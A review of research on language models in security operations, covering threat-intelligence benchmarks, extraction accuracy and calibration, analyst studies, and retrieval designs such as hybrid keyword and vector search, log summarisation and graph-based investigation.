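CTIBench (Alam et al., 2024) is the usual starting point for measuring these skills. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) describes its tasks as matching CVE descriptions to types of flaw, predicting severity scores, extracting ATT&CK techniques from reports and naming the attacker behind an incident. *CTIConnect* (2025) points out that CTIBench covered only a few models and gave them no documents to search. AthenaBench, a 2025 successor, removes duplicates and draws new questions from live databases, which makes it harder for a model to do well by remembering published answers. It also adds a task on recommending countermeasures.

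*CyberSOCEval* (2025) uses longer and messier material. Its multiple-choice questions cover reports from sandboxes (isolated machines that record what a malicious program does) and threat reports supplied as page images. A question can have several correct options, so the benchmark measures both exact matches and the overlap between the chosen and correct options. A model that picks only two of three correct options scores zero on the first measure and two thirds on the second.

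Analysts rarely choose from a list of possible answers, so *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) takes its tasks from a working threat-intelligence team. Models judge the relevance of articles, follow leads across web pages and draft reports. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), its results show that scores on structured benchmarks do not predict performance on this open-ended work. The evidence comes from a single organisation.

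Scores also depend heavily on the source material. In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), three models identified ATT&CK techniques from sandbox reports with an F1 of 0.71. Qian cites a 2026 evaluation by Ryan and colleagues in which open-weight models reached only 0.22 on threat reports.

The three models in the sandbox test also missed most indicators, finding only 363 to 461 of the 1,472 labelled ones, a recall of 25% to 31%. For file indicators, their precision averaged 0.80, compared with 0.07 and 0.40 for two sets of simple rules. For values with a recognisable format, such as hashes and IP addresses, it may work better to have ordinary software list every candidate and use the model only to judge which ones matter.

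### Accuracy on full-length reports

Mezzi and colleagues argue that earlier studies got good results because they used very short texts, in some cases single sentences of about 20 words. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, all from 2024, on 350 real reports averaging 3,009 words. The prompt gave the model the role of a threat-intelligence analyst, divided the task into steps and required output in JSON, a standard structured format. The table gives the range of results across the three models.

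| Item to extract | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Exploited CVEs | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.76–0.80 | 0.81–0.85 |
| Attack method | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.56–0.75 |

About three in ten of the extracted CVEs were wrong, and the models missed at least one in ten of those they should have found. Examples in the prompt helped all three models extract CVEs but made them worse at naming the attacker. Mezzi and colleagues think the main cause of errors is that a report on one attack also discusses other groups and older campaigns.

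Qian's results with 2026 models support that explanation. On 93 reports from the same collection, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash found 81% to 98% of the reference answers, depending on the type of item, but their precision was only 0.06 to 0.34. GLM-5.3-Flash listed about 15 CVEs per report, although the reference never listed more than two. The larger GPT-6.1-Sol had a precision of 0.057 for CVEs. Qian's scoring is stricter and counts every CVE outside the incident's main ones as an error, so these figures do not show that models got worse after 2024.

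Qian also examined a sample of 360 extractions, with two other language models doing most of the labelling. After weighting, 65.6% were background mentions, like the CVE in the example above. Another 19.9% were relevant to the incident but missing from the reference answers, and only 1.2% had no support in the text. Telling a model not to invent facts would therefore prevent few of these errors. Narrowing the schema to the main items improved the results for attacker groups but not for CVEs.

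The evidence the models quoted was also weak, supporting the extracted value in 24% to 40% of cases under a strict text match. The strict match is part of the problem, because it fails when a report contains "malicious hyperlink" and the model correctly answers "Spearphishing Link".

The 2024 models did far worse without a report to read. When Mezzi and colleagues gave them a group's name and description and asked which CVEs it had exploited, the models recalled between 6% and 17% of them.

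### Consistency and confidence

Mezzi and colleagues ran each task ten times with identical input and the randomness setting at zero. They conclude that the models are inconsistent, but the evidence is thin for extraction. The widest interval for any average score spanned 0.02, for example from 0.58 to 0.60. Average scores can stay steady while individual answers change, so these intervals don't measure how often an analyst who asked twice would get two different CVEs.

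Poor calibration is a more serious problem. A model is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so zero is perfect. GPT-4o's error was between 0.13 and 0.28 when confidence was calculated from its token probabilities. Qian asked newer models to state their confidence and found errors of 0.53 to 0.94. Their stated confidence was typically 80% to 90% or more, but only 5% to 32% of their answers matched the reference.

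Repeating the extraction gave a better signal of which answers were correct. Qian ran each extraction five times and ranked the answers by how often they recurred. Precision among the top 30% was 12 to 23 percentage points higher than overall. In a simulation, reviewing the top 20% of CVEs would have covered 96% of the correct ones. The ranking failed for attacker groups, where 11 of the first 13 items were wrong.

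Agreement between runs also does not show whether the report is true. When Qian added one false sentence to each of 45 reports, one of the two cheaper models attached an invented CVE to the incident in 43 reports, and the other did so in all 45. Invented entries recurred in about 89% of repeated runs. Repeated runs can help a team decide what to review first, but the team still has to do the review.

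### How analysts use assistants

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the queries involved understanding or writing computer commands, 22% writing or editing text, and 11% code. Three quarters of the multi-step conversations had only two or three queries. Use varied widely between analysts, one of whom sent about 600 queries.

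*AI cybersecurity study*, from the Australian research agency CSIRO, reports that analysts preferred the model to give them evidence and context to support their own decisions. The set-up also encouraged this, because the model could not access eSentire's internal systems and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It therefore often lacked the information needed to judge an alert.

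The university assistant that Banstola and colleagues studied had access to internal logs. It ran on local models, mainly GLM-4.7-Flash, and six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 alerts between April and July 2026. They kept some or all of its text in 91% of their closing reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67%, and nobody independently checked the verdicts. Analysts used it more readily once it attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted, because they could check a claim without repeating the search. The team estimates that the heaviest users saved 30% to 50% of their time, but this relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes.

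Microsoft ran two randomised trials of its own products, comparing analysts with and without a model. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises the earlier one, a 2023 trial of Security Copilot with 149 novices. Those with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 7% more accurate.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a vendor-run trial in which 167 outside analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts and reasons found an estimated 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those working alone. This estimate assumes that analysts skip every email the agent calls harmless and that the agent is always right, as it was on these emails. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the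 estimate fell to 3.1 times.

The trial also tested what happens when the agent is wrong. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email for which the researchers had prepared a false "harmless" verdict with a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw the verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those without the agent. Such over-reliance was also a central concern for the SOC staff Thurner and colleagues interviewed.

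Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails the agent has cleared, because they tend to agree with it. But analysts who saw the agent's false verdict still caught more than half of the emails it had wrongly cleared. If the agent closed such cases itself, nobody would catch them.

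## How retrieval supplies current threat knowledge

Retrieval can supply records of flaws that became public after a model's training. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model whose training data ends in 2020 must respond to CVE-2021-44228, a flaw in a widely used logging library. Given only the logs, the model proposes isolating the affected machine, but when its prompt also includes published guidance, it proposes measures against that flaw.

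Paul, Alemi and Macwan (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Proactive Threat Intelligence for Automated Reasoning*, saw a similar difference in a working system. When they asked GPT-4o about CVE-2024-39471, a flaw in the Linux kernel, it replied that it had no information. When the prompt included the matching record, it described the cause and the fix. Retrieval only helps if the search finds the right record, which is often the hardest part.

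### Preparing the documents

The first step is to collect the sources and keep them up to date. Paul and colleagues' system downloads four public feeds. The first contains 255,158 CVE records, and the second contains 963 CWE entries. The third has 251,953 scores from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. The fourth is a US government catalogue of 1,126 flaws that attackers have already exploited. Each update processes only new entries.

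Software then splits long documents into chunks. Dinis, Tavares and Correia (2025), in *Large Language Models for Explainable Threat Intelligence*, used 1,000-character chunks with a 100-character overlap, so that a sentence at a boundary is less likely to lose its context. Smaller chunks can match a narrow question more closely, but they more often separate related facts, such as a CVE number and the affected versions. Alhuzali (2025), in *LLM-powered threat intelligence*, therefore linked 500-character chunks to the 2,000-character passages they came from.

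An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding, or vector. The model that Paul and colleagues chose produces 768 numbers per chunk. A vector database stores the vectors with the original text and details such as the source and page. Comparing a question with every vector in a large collection would be slow, so these databases usually search approximately, checking only the most promising candidates. Many systems also build a keyword index, which records the chunks that contain each word.

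### Searching by meaning and by exact string

When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector. The database then looks for the chunks whose vectors point in the most similar direction, usually measured by cosine similarity:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the similarity. For example, if a question has the vector (3, 4), a chunk at (4, 3) has a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a chunk at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0.

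Embedding search works well when a question and a document describe the same thing in different words, but it is unreliable for exact strings. A CVE number has very little meaning of its own, and an embedding model produces almost the same vector for two numbers that differ by one digit. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tug-of-War within A Decade* that neighbouring CVE numbers often have similar descriptions, which makes them even harder to tell apart. File hashes have the same problem, since a hash that differs by one character belongs to a different file.

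Paul and colleagues' database contained a record for CVE-2024-3273, a critical flaw in some D-Link storage devices, but a question about the flaw's "resolution" retrieved only unrelated text. Searching for the CVE number alone found the record. The extra words in the question had apparently moved its vector away from the right chunk.

Keyword search handles exact strings much better. The usual scoring method is BM25, which adds up a score for each query term *q* that appears in a chunk *D*:

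BM25(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b|D| / L))

Here *f* is the number of times the term appears in the chunk, |*D*| is the chunk's length and *L* is the average length. The constant *k* limits the benefit of repeating a term, and *b* controls the adjustment for length. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare terms more weight. If *n* of the *N* chunks contain the term,

IDF(q) = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1).

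In a collection of 250,000 chunks, a CVE number that appears in one chunk has an IDF of 12.0, compared with 0.7 for a word that appears in half of them. One exact match on the number can therefore outweigh matches on many ordinary words.

Keyword search has trouble with paraphrases. A threat report may state that an attacker "harvested credentials from memory", while ATT&CK lists the technique under the name "LSASS Memory". The only word they share is "memory". Security systems therefore often combine keyword and semantic search, an approach called hybrid search.

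### Merging, reranking and citing

The two searches produce scores on different scales. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher, in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, avoided this problem by using only each document's position in the lists:

score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

The sum covers every list in which the document appears. Suppose document A ranks first by embedding and fifth by keyword, while document B ranks third by embedding and first by keyword.

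| Document | Embedding search | Keyword search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/61 = 0.0164 | 1/65 = 0.0154 | 0.0318 |
| B | 1/63 = 0.0159 | 1/61 = 0.0164 | 0.0323 |

Document B narrowly ranks first. Cormack and colleagues found that the merged ranking consistently outperformed every individual ranking it combined. Azure AI Search, Microsoft's commercial search service, uses the same method (*Hybrid search using vectors and full text in Azure AI Search*).

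The formula favours documents that both searches find, so it can rank exact matches for an identifier too low. If the keyword search ranks the right CVE record first but the embedding search misses it, the record scores only 0.0164. A vaguely related document that ranks 40th in both lists scores 2/100 = 0.0200 and is placed above it. A system that recognises a CVE number or hash in the question should therefore look it up directly or give exact matches extra weight.

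Many systems then rerank the best candidates with a second model that reads the question and each chunk together. This is slower than comparing stored vectors, so it is practical only for a short list. Alhuzali's system retrieves ten chunks and keeps three. Reranking cannot recover a document that the first search missed, and it may add little even when the document is among the candidates. One group of tasks in *CTIConnect* involves matching entries between catalogues, such as finding the CWE type behind a CVE. Reranking the top 50 candidates raised GPT-4o's F1 on these tasks from 0.677 to 0.708. Having the model rewrite the question in the target catalogue's vocabulary before searching raised it to 0.977.

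Finally, the application combines the selected chunks, the question and its instructions into a prompt. The order of the chunks can matter. In a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, cited by Alhuzali, models performed significantly worse when the relevant text was in the middle of the retrieved material. Paul and colleagues instructed the model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. In the D-Link case, its answer was that the retrieved text didn't mention the flaw, so the user could at least see that the search had failed.

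Each chunk needs a stable label so that the model can cite it. Dinis and colleagues build each label from the file name, the page and the chunk's position on that page. If the prompt includes the labels and requires the model to cite them, software can check that each cited chunk was in the prompt, and an analyst can open the right page. A separate check is still needed to confirm that the passage supports the claim.

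### Tests with and without retrieval

In *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Borah, Alam and Rastogi (2025) measured how much each part of the search contributes. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, on two question sets from an existing benchmark. One has 466 true-or-false statements about specific CVEs, with a document store focused on CVE records from 2024. The other has 103 multiple-choice questions about types of flaw, with the CWE catalogue as the source.

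Their hybrid search puts keyword and embedding scores on a common scale and takes a weighted average, rather than using ranks. For questions that contain a CVE number, it also adds 1.0 to the score of any chunk with the same number. The weighted average cannot exceed 1, so this normally puts exact matches first.

| Text supplied to the model | CVE statements | CWE questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 85.4% |
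| Results of embedding search | 57.6% | 86.4% |
| Results of hybrid search | 62.5% | 92.2% |
| Results of hybrid search with CVE matching | 72.7% | – |
| The right information, prepared by hand | 82.8% | – |

Without retrieval, the model answered "false" to every CVE statement, so its 59.2% score is the share of statements that were false. Embedding search alone scored slightly lower. Most of the improvement came from a very simple rule, matching the CVE number. Reducing the randomness setting from 0.7 to 0.01 raised the best automated result to 76.3%. Retrieval had less to add for the CWE catalogue, which changes slowly, because the model already scored 85.4% without it. Retrieval raised that score to 92.2%, a gain of seven questions.

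The model got about one in six CVE statements wrong even with the right information. Borah and colleagues attribute some errors to messy formatting, such as missing sentence breaks, but their main example is doubtful. They counted the model as wrong for answering "false" to the statement that CVE-2024-5022 affects Firefox for iOS. The retrieved record lists Focus for iOS, a separate Mozilla browser, so the model appears to have been right.

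Alhuzali's system, RAGIntel, had much less success. It searches ATT&CK's pages on techniques, attacker groups, software and campaigns, using hybrid search followed by reranking. The test used 339 queries, in which four older models had to identify the techniques in an attack description or the attacker behind a report. All 12 combinations of model and dataset scored lower with retrieval than without it, though Alhuzali describes the results as comparable. On 60 attack descriptions, for example, GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.474 to 0.150 with RAGIntel, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.217 to 0.153.

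The scoring may exaggerate the loss. Alhuzali scored the RAGIntel answers with RAGAS, a software library that uses a language model to split texts into individual claims and compare them. Several studies of retrieval for security use RAGAS or measures modelled on it.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Context recall | Share of the claims in the reference answer that the retrieved text supports |
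| Context precision | How highly the search ranks the relevant chunks; with relevant chunks first and third, (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83 |
| Faithfulness | Share of the claims in the model's answer that the retrieved text supports |
| Factual correctness | F1 between the claims in the model's answer and those in the reference answer |

Many reference answers in this test were just lists of technique numbers, so a model's explanation of its choice could count as extra, unsupported claims. One report described attacks on Israeli organisations by a group called OilRig, with the name removed. Both GPT models answered APT34, another name for the same group, and GPT-4o mini added "also known as OILRIG", but both scored zero for factual correctness. BART, a much older model, mostly copied the retrieved text and received the highest faithfulness score, 0.776.

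Retrieval also failed in that example. All three chunks were reference lists from the bottom of ATT&CK pages, containing little more than the titles and dates of old reports. Removing these lists before splitting the pages would have been a simple improvement.

Three other differences probably help explain why Borah and colleagues saw a gain and Alhuzali did not. A CVE number in the question leads directly to one record, whereas an attack description has to be matched to several techniques that are worded differently. Llama lacked the information in the 2024 CVE records, but the GPT models already contained a good deal about ATT&CK and well-known attacker groups. A true-or-false statement usually depends on a single fact, while RAGIntel had only three chunks to cover a whole attack.

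The results from *CTIConnect* fit this explanation. Its researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5, on 691 questions. The table shows average F1 scores.

| Task | No retrieval | Embedding search | Search adapted to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries between catalogues | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Naming the ATT&CK techniques in a report | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Naming the types of flaw in a report | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

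Retrieval helped greatly when the answer was an exact catalogue entry that models rarely remember. It helped much less with interpreting reports, and could even lower scores. GPT-5's F1 for naming techniques fell from 0.83 without retrieval to 0.74 with plain embedding search, because models tended to include wrongly retrieved techniques in their answers. An adapted search, which split each passage into separate actions and looked up each one, raised GPT-5's score to 0.90. Teams should therefore also test their system without retrieval, especially with a strong model.

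### Adding outside lookups for incident response

Threat reports help a SOC recognise an attacker's methods, but the SOC also needs to know whether anyone has reported a particular address or file. In *Advancing Autonomous Incident Response*, Tellache, Amara Korba and colleagues (2025) combined a store of reports with queries to VirusTotal, which collects information on suspicious files, domains and addresses.

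Their system first extracts the indicators of compromise from an alert and looks up each one in VirusTotal. This exact lookup avoids the weakness of embeddings with exact strings. A language model then rewrites the alert as a fuller description of the incident, including the VirusTotal results. The system uses this description to search a vector database of public reports on attacker groups, since a raw alert shares little wording with a report. Finally, GPT-4o receives the alert, the VirusTotal results and the matching passages, and writes an explanation and a response plan. Its instructions require it to name any matching report and to give no answer if the supplied material doesn't support one.

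Tellache and colleagues tested the system on 100 real alerts from their company and ten from attacks they simulated. Three other language models rated the results from 1 to 5 on whether the answer addressed the alert, whether the retrieved material was relevant, and whether that material supported the answer (groundedness). One security expert at the company also rated the ten simulated cases.

| Average rating | Real alerts, model judges | Simulated alerts, model judges | Simulated alerts, expert |
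|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 4.26–4.97 | 4.80–5.00 | 4.20 |
| Context relevance | 3.15–3.62 | 4.00–4.55 | 4.10 |
| Groundedness | 4.19–4.53 | 4.55–4.80 | 4.10 |

The expert rated answer relevance and groundedness lower than all three models did. Tellache and colleagues still regard the expert's ratings as confirming the automated method, but ten cases rated by one colleague are weak evidence for that.

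The groundedness scores for the real alerts are particularly hard to accept. Many of those alerts were false alarms or contained indicators that VirusTotal did not recognise. Tellache and colleagues explain that in such cases the system wrote a coherent response that was not based on the retrieved material. Yet all three judges gave the answers an average groundedness above 4. The context ratings also have a problem: the prompt asked the judges to evaluate the response but showed them only the alert and the retrieved text.

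None of the three ratings measures whether the recommended action was right, so a detailed plan for containing a harmless event could score well on relevance. The study also did not test GPT-4o without retrieval, so it cannot show how much the reports and lookups improved the plans.

### Failures that need no attacker

The most basic retrieval failure is missing the relevant document. Teams can measure this with context recall or with the rank of a known correct document. *CTIConnect* found that, under plain embedding search, the right entry ranked 4.2 on average for matching catalogue entries, 6.5 for interpreting a report, and 9.2 for questions that combined several reports. An application that passes on only the top five results would often leave out the evidence. Part of the problem was that the same attacker can have different names. One company's reports may refer to "APT29" and another's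 to "Cozy Bear". A list of known aliases or a search over a graph of linked entities can help with this.

Similarity search is unsuitable for some questions. Paul and colleagues asked their system for CVEs with high EPSS scores and presented its answer as a success, but the highest score it listed was 0.297. According to the percentile in the same answer, about 7,600 other flaws in the feed scored higher. One that they mention elsewhere scored 0.613. Similarity search finds text that resembles the question but doesn't sort numbers, whereas an ordinary database query would have given the right list.

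Outdated and conflicting entries are harder to notice, because the search appears to have worked. Zhou and colleagues report that more than 30,000 of the roughly 200,000 vulnerabilities found in the past decade have since had their records changed. A model may have been trained on the old version of a record, and a document store may contain both the old and new versions. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) lists contradictory knowledge as one of three basic ways models fail at threat intelligence work.

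Zhou and colleagues collected the old and new versions of more than 1,000 high-severity CVE records and tested whether models could give the updated information. GPT-4o mini had an answer correctness of 0.32 without retrieval and 0.28 with plain embedding search, which had a context recall of 0.01. When the researchers kept each record together while splitting the documents and gave keyword search three quarters of the weight, context recall rose to 0.46 and answer correctness to 0.83. Two smaller models that they trained to prefer updated information scored 0.83 and 0.88 with the improved search. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better retrieval. Storing the date of the last change with every chunk would let an application discard old versions, or label them when a question is about what changed.

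A model can also receive the right document and fail to use it. *CTIConnect* measured this on 100 selected questions by separating the cases in which retrieval succeeded from those in which it failed. With correct evidence, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had an average F1 of 89%, compared with 61% for two much smaller models. With incorrect evidence, GPT-5 still reached 42%, presumably by relying on what it already knew, while the smallest model reached 18%. Ignoring the retrieved text is therefore sometimes right, but a reader who sees only the answer and its citations may not realise that the model did so.

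The opposite error is to claim more than the sources support. Faithfulness is the usual measure, but a useless answer can score high on it. In Zhou and colleagues' test, plain embedding search scored 0.70 for faithfulness even though it found almost nothing relevant. Its answers scored only 0.01 for relevance to the question, which suggests that the model mostly declined to answer, and a refusal contains few unsupported claims. With better retrieval, the answers became far more accurate while faithfulness fell to 0.49, so a team that compared the two systems by faithfulness alone would choose the worse one.

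These scores also depend on the model that does the judging. Dinis and colleagues report faithfulness consistently above 0.8 for seven models answering questions about 52 threat reports. Unlike most other studies, they checked 2,050 of the automated judgements by hand and found that generally 90% to 97% were correct. When up to 10% of judgements are wrong, a difference of a few points between two systems may not be real.

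## Searching logs, graphs and several sources during an investigation

Document search works when one passage contains the answer, but an investigation may have no such passage. The evidence is in logs far too long for a model to read in full, and the answer often depends on links between records. For example, an alert contains an internal address, a login record connects that address to a user, and a web log shows what the user downloaded. No single record explains the incident, and a similarity search may not return all three.

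### Filtering logs before the model reads them

*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for investigating incidents whose logs are too long for a model to read at once. In one test case, a malware infection that began on a fake Google Authenticator download page left 3,694 log entries, but Claude Sonnet 4 could read only 158 at a time.

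The system first runs a library of fixed queries on the logs. Each query selects one kind of activity, such as serious intrusion alerts, logins or file downloads, then groups and counts the matches. This turns thousands of entries into a few short summaries, which the system stores with their embeddings. For each question, it retrieves the seven closest summaries and gives them to the model with a brief description of the network. The prompt tells the model to cite specific evidence or say that the data doesn't contain the answer.

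In the Authenticator case, the alert summary showed malware traffic from one internal address but not which user was involved. The login summary linked that address to a workstation and an employee's account, and the download summary showed a script arriving from an outside server. The same address appeared in all three summaries, so the model could identify whose machine had downloaded the attacker's script.

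Cadet and colleagues asked five questions about each infection. Three were about the victim's machine address, machine name and user account. The other two were about the attack infrastructure: the domains that delivered the malware and the command-and-control servers that send instructions to infected machines. The team scored all five questions on four infections, and scored questions with several correct answers, mostly infrastructure questions, on a larger set of 17.

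| Model | Recall, all questions, 4 infections | Recall, multi-answer questions, 17 infections | Precision, multi-answer questions, 17 infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 88% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 78% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 52% | 65% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 90% | 49% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 49% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 51% | 28% |
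| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 45% | 27% |

An analysis cost about $0.12 with Claude and $0.008 with DeepSeek, and took just over a minute with either. Llama and Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model from Cisco, ran on local hardware.

The perfect scores on four infections clearly overstate how well the system works. Precision on the larger set may be somewhat higher than measured, because the reference answers list only confirmed indicators. In one case, the system reported an unlisted domain that shared a server with a known malicious one. Other false alarms were real mistakes. In another case, GPT-5.2 listed five addresses as command-and-control servers, but two belonged to Microsoft services. DeepSeek evaluated the same addresses and kept only the correct one.

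The results for the OpenAI models may also contain an error, because some of their counts match in a way that is hard to explain as coincidence. In ten of the 17 infections, all four models have the same number of reported indicators and the same number of correct ones, including 3 correct out of 32 in one case.

### What the test without retrieval shows

Cadet and colleagues also gave four models as many raw logs from the Authenticator case as would fit. All four identified the victim's machine, but none found the fake domain or any of the three command-and-control servers. The team concludes that retrieval is essential.

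That conclusion is broader than the test supports. The models received only the earliest log entries, between 0.6% and 4.3% of the total, and these mostly recorded normal startup activity. The evidence of the attack came later, so no model could have found it. The test shows that reading only the start of a log is a bad strategy, but not which part of the system accounts for the difference in results.

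The fixed queries probably matter more than the embedding search. In a separate test on a simulated intrusion, nine queries produced nine summaries and the model received all of them, so the embedding search did not filter any out. In the Authenticator case, Claude's recall rose from 60% with one summary to 93% with three and 100% with seven, which suggests that giving the model more summaries is safer than selecting only a few.

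When the model depends on fixed queries, it never receives data on activity that they miss. Cadet and colleagues developed the queries for the types of attack in their tests and checked them against known attack data, which probably raised the scores. The two query libraries cover 16 of roughly 200 ATT&CK techniques. For one infection, the team had to change a filter that normally removes traffic to Google's services as noise, because the malware had arrived from a Google storage address.

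Intrusion alerts alone were also not enough, with a recall of 40%. They showed the infected machine's address and the command-and-control servers, but not the machine's name, the user or the domain where the infection began.

### Reconstructing an attack step by step

The simulated intrusion came from a private exercise on a Windows network. Llama 3.1 70B had to describe what the attacker did in each of three windows of about five minutes. It found 22 of the 26 steps and reported no false ones. In one part of the attack, one record showed a request for a login certificate in the administrator's name, another showed that an ordinary user had received the certificate, and later records showed a login as the administrator. Each operation was legitimate by itself, but the model connected them and identified the takeover. It also sometimes recommended disabling the administrator account, which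 the team considered unworkable.

Longer windows made the results much worse. Five minutes of activity produced about 40 kilobytes of summaries, while the full 15 minutes produced about 100, more than the prompt could hold. Claude's score fell from 96% to 62%. Cadet and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing text and partly to the model summarising the attack instead of listing each step. Asking for a separate entry for each step addresses the second problem, but it can't recover records that were left out of the prompt.

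Another prompt change dealt with confusion between user and machine accounts. Windows machines have their own accounts, with names ending in a dollar sign, and GPT-5.2 kept giving the machine's account when asked for the user's. Retrieving more summaries did not correct this. The revised question explicitly asks for the human user and rules out names ending in a dollar sign, a distinction an analyst would make without being told.

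These details probably matter in other systems too. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, 2026) tested five frontier models on more than 50 log investigations and found that their errors varied with the data format, the prompt and the task.

### Following links in a graph

A graph stores entities, such as domains, addresses and attacker groups, as nodes, and the relationships between them as connections called edges. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (Kabra, Paliwal and Hanawal, 2026) describes how Microsoft's GraphRAG software builds a graph from reports. A language model extracts the entities and relationships from each chunk of text, then summarises what the reports say about each entity. The software groups closely connected entities into communities, and the model summarises those too.

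Local search finds the entities closest in meaning to a question, follows their edges, and collects the connected entities and the passages that mention them. Global search answers from the community summaries, which suits broad questions about a large collection. On a short report with fewer than three or four communities, global search returned almost nothing.

Logs can also form a provenance graph, in which the nodes are entities such as processes and files, and the edges record causal events, such as one process starting another (*Minos*, 2026). An investigator can follow these edges backwards from a suspicious file to the program that created it.

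Suppose a workstation has contacted the domain files-sync.example, and an analyst asks which known group has used the server behind it. The answer is split between two invented records:

> (A) Domain lookup log: files-sync.example resolved to 198.51.100.7 on 3 May.
>
> (B) Threat report: In April, the group Grey Heron controlled infected machines from 198.51.100.7.

A vector search will probably find record A, because it names the domain. Record B doesn't mention the domain, and the question doesn't mention the address, so B has to compete with every other passage about a group and its servers. Keyword search has the same problem. In a graph, both records connect to the same address:

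files-sync.example → resolves to → 198.51.100.7 → used by → Grey Heron

The software starts at the domain and reaches the group in two steps.

The path is only a lead, because hosting companies rent the same address to different customers, sometimes at the same time, and Grey Heron may have nothing to do with the domain. The dates would help an analyst judge this, but an extracted relationship can easily omit them. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* that a compact relationship may also omit a negation, a condition or a statement of uncertainty. Their system, EffiRAG, therefore uses the graph mainly to locate passages and gives the model the original text to answer from. This is sensible for threat reports, where "may have used" and "used" can lead to very different decisions.

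### Letting the model choose the next search

A model could answer the same question without a graph by searching for the domain, reading the address in record A, and then searching for that address. This is agentic retrieval, in which the model uses the results of one search to choose the next.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested a tightly limited investigation process. It begins with a fixed query that counts the events and lists the most common alerts and addresses. The model then chooses up to four prepared database queries, may write one of its own, and picks keywords to search for in text logs. In a second call, the model summarises the results. In a third, it classifies the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain, or requests another round, up to a maximum of two rounds.

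Eilertsen and colleagues report significantly more accurate verdicts than the same models gave without this process. The evidence is narrow, because the logs came from only two periods on one web server, one with an attack and one without. Running each model 100 times shows how consistently it handled those two cases, but little about how it would handle other alerts. A weakness of the design is that the final call receives only the summary, so it can't use evidence the summary left out.

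Agentic search can also run on a graph. *OCR-APT* (2025) has a model write an attack report from suspicious parts of a provenance graph. The model then selects the most important indicator in the report to investigate next and uses the results to extend the report.

The main danger is that a poor early choice affects every later step. A model that searches for the wrong address may find nothing and take this as a sign of safety. This mistake led most of the methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested to close alerts about real attacks.

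### A comparison on threat reports

Hamzić, Skopik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RAG for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, compared four designs using five models and 3,300 questions. The first used plain vector search. In the second, which used only a graph, the model translated each question into Cypher, a query language for graphs, and retried if the query failed. The third, an "agentic" design, added a step in which the model criticised and repaired the query. "Agentic" has a narrower meaning here than in the previous examples, because the model corrected queries but did not decide what to investigate next. The fourth, a hybrid, ran a graph query and a text search in parallel and merged the results.

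Another language model scored each answer out of 50, mainly for agreement with a reference answer. The table shows the average difference in score from vector search.

| Question type | Graph only | Graph with query repair | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup | +13.0 | +22.8 | +18.2 |
| One relationship | +5.3 | +15.4 | +15.0 |
| Several relationships | +10.4 | +17.6 | +15.2 |
| Analyst-style | −17.7 | −8.7 | +4.3 |
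| Unanswerable | −11.8 | +1.2 | −4.8 |
| All questions | +1.3 | +10.7 | +11.7 |
| Average time per question, by model | 6–128 s | 4–11 s | 5–47 s |

Vector search took between 0.9 and 4 seconds on average, depending on the model, so the graph-only design was much slower for almost no overall gain. The repair design's reported times may be too low, because it is described as starting from the graph-only system's output and the times appear to leave that stage out.

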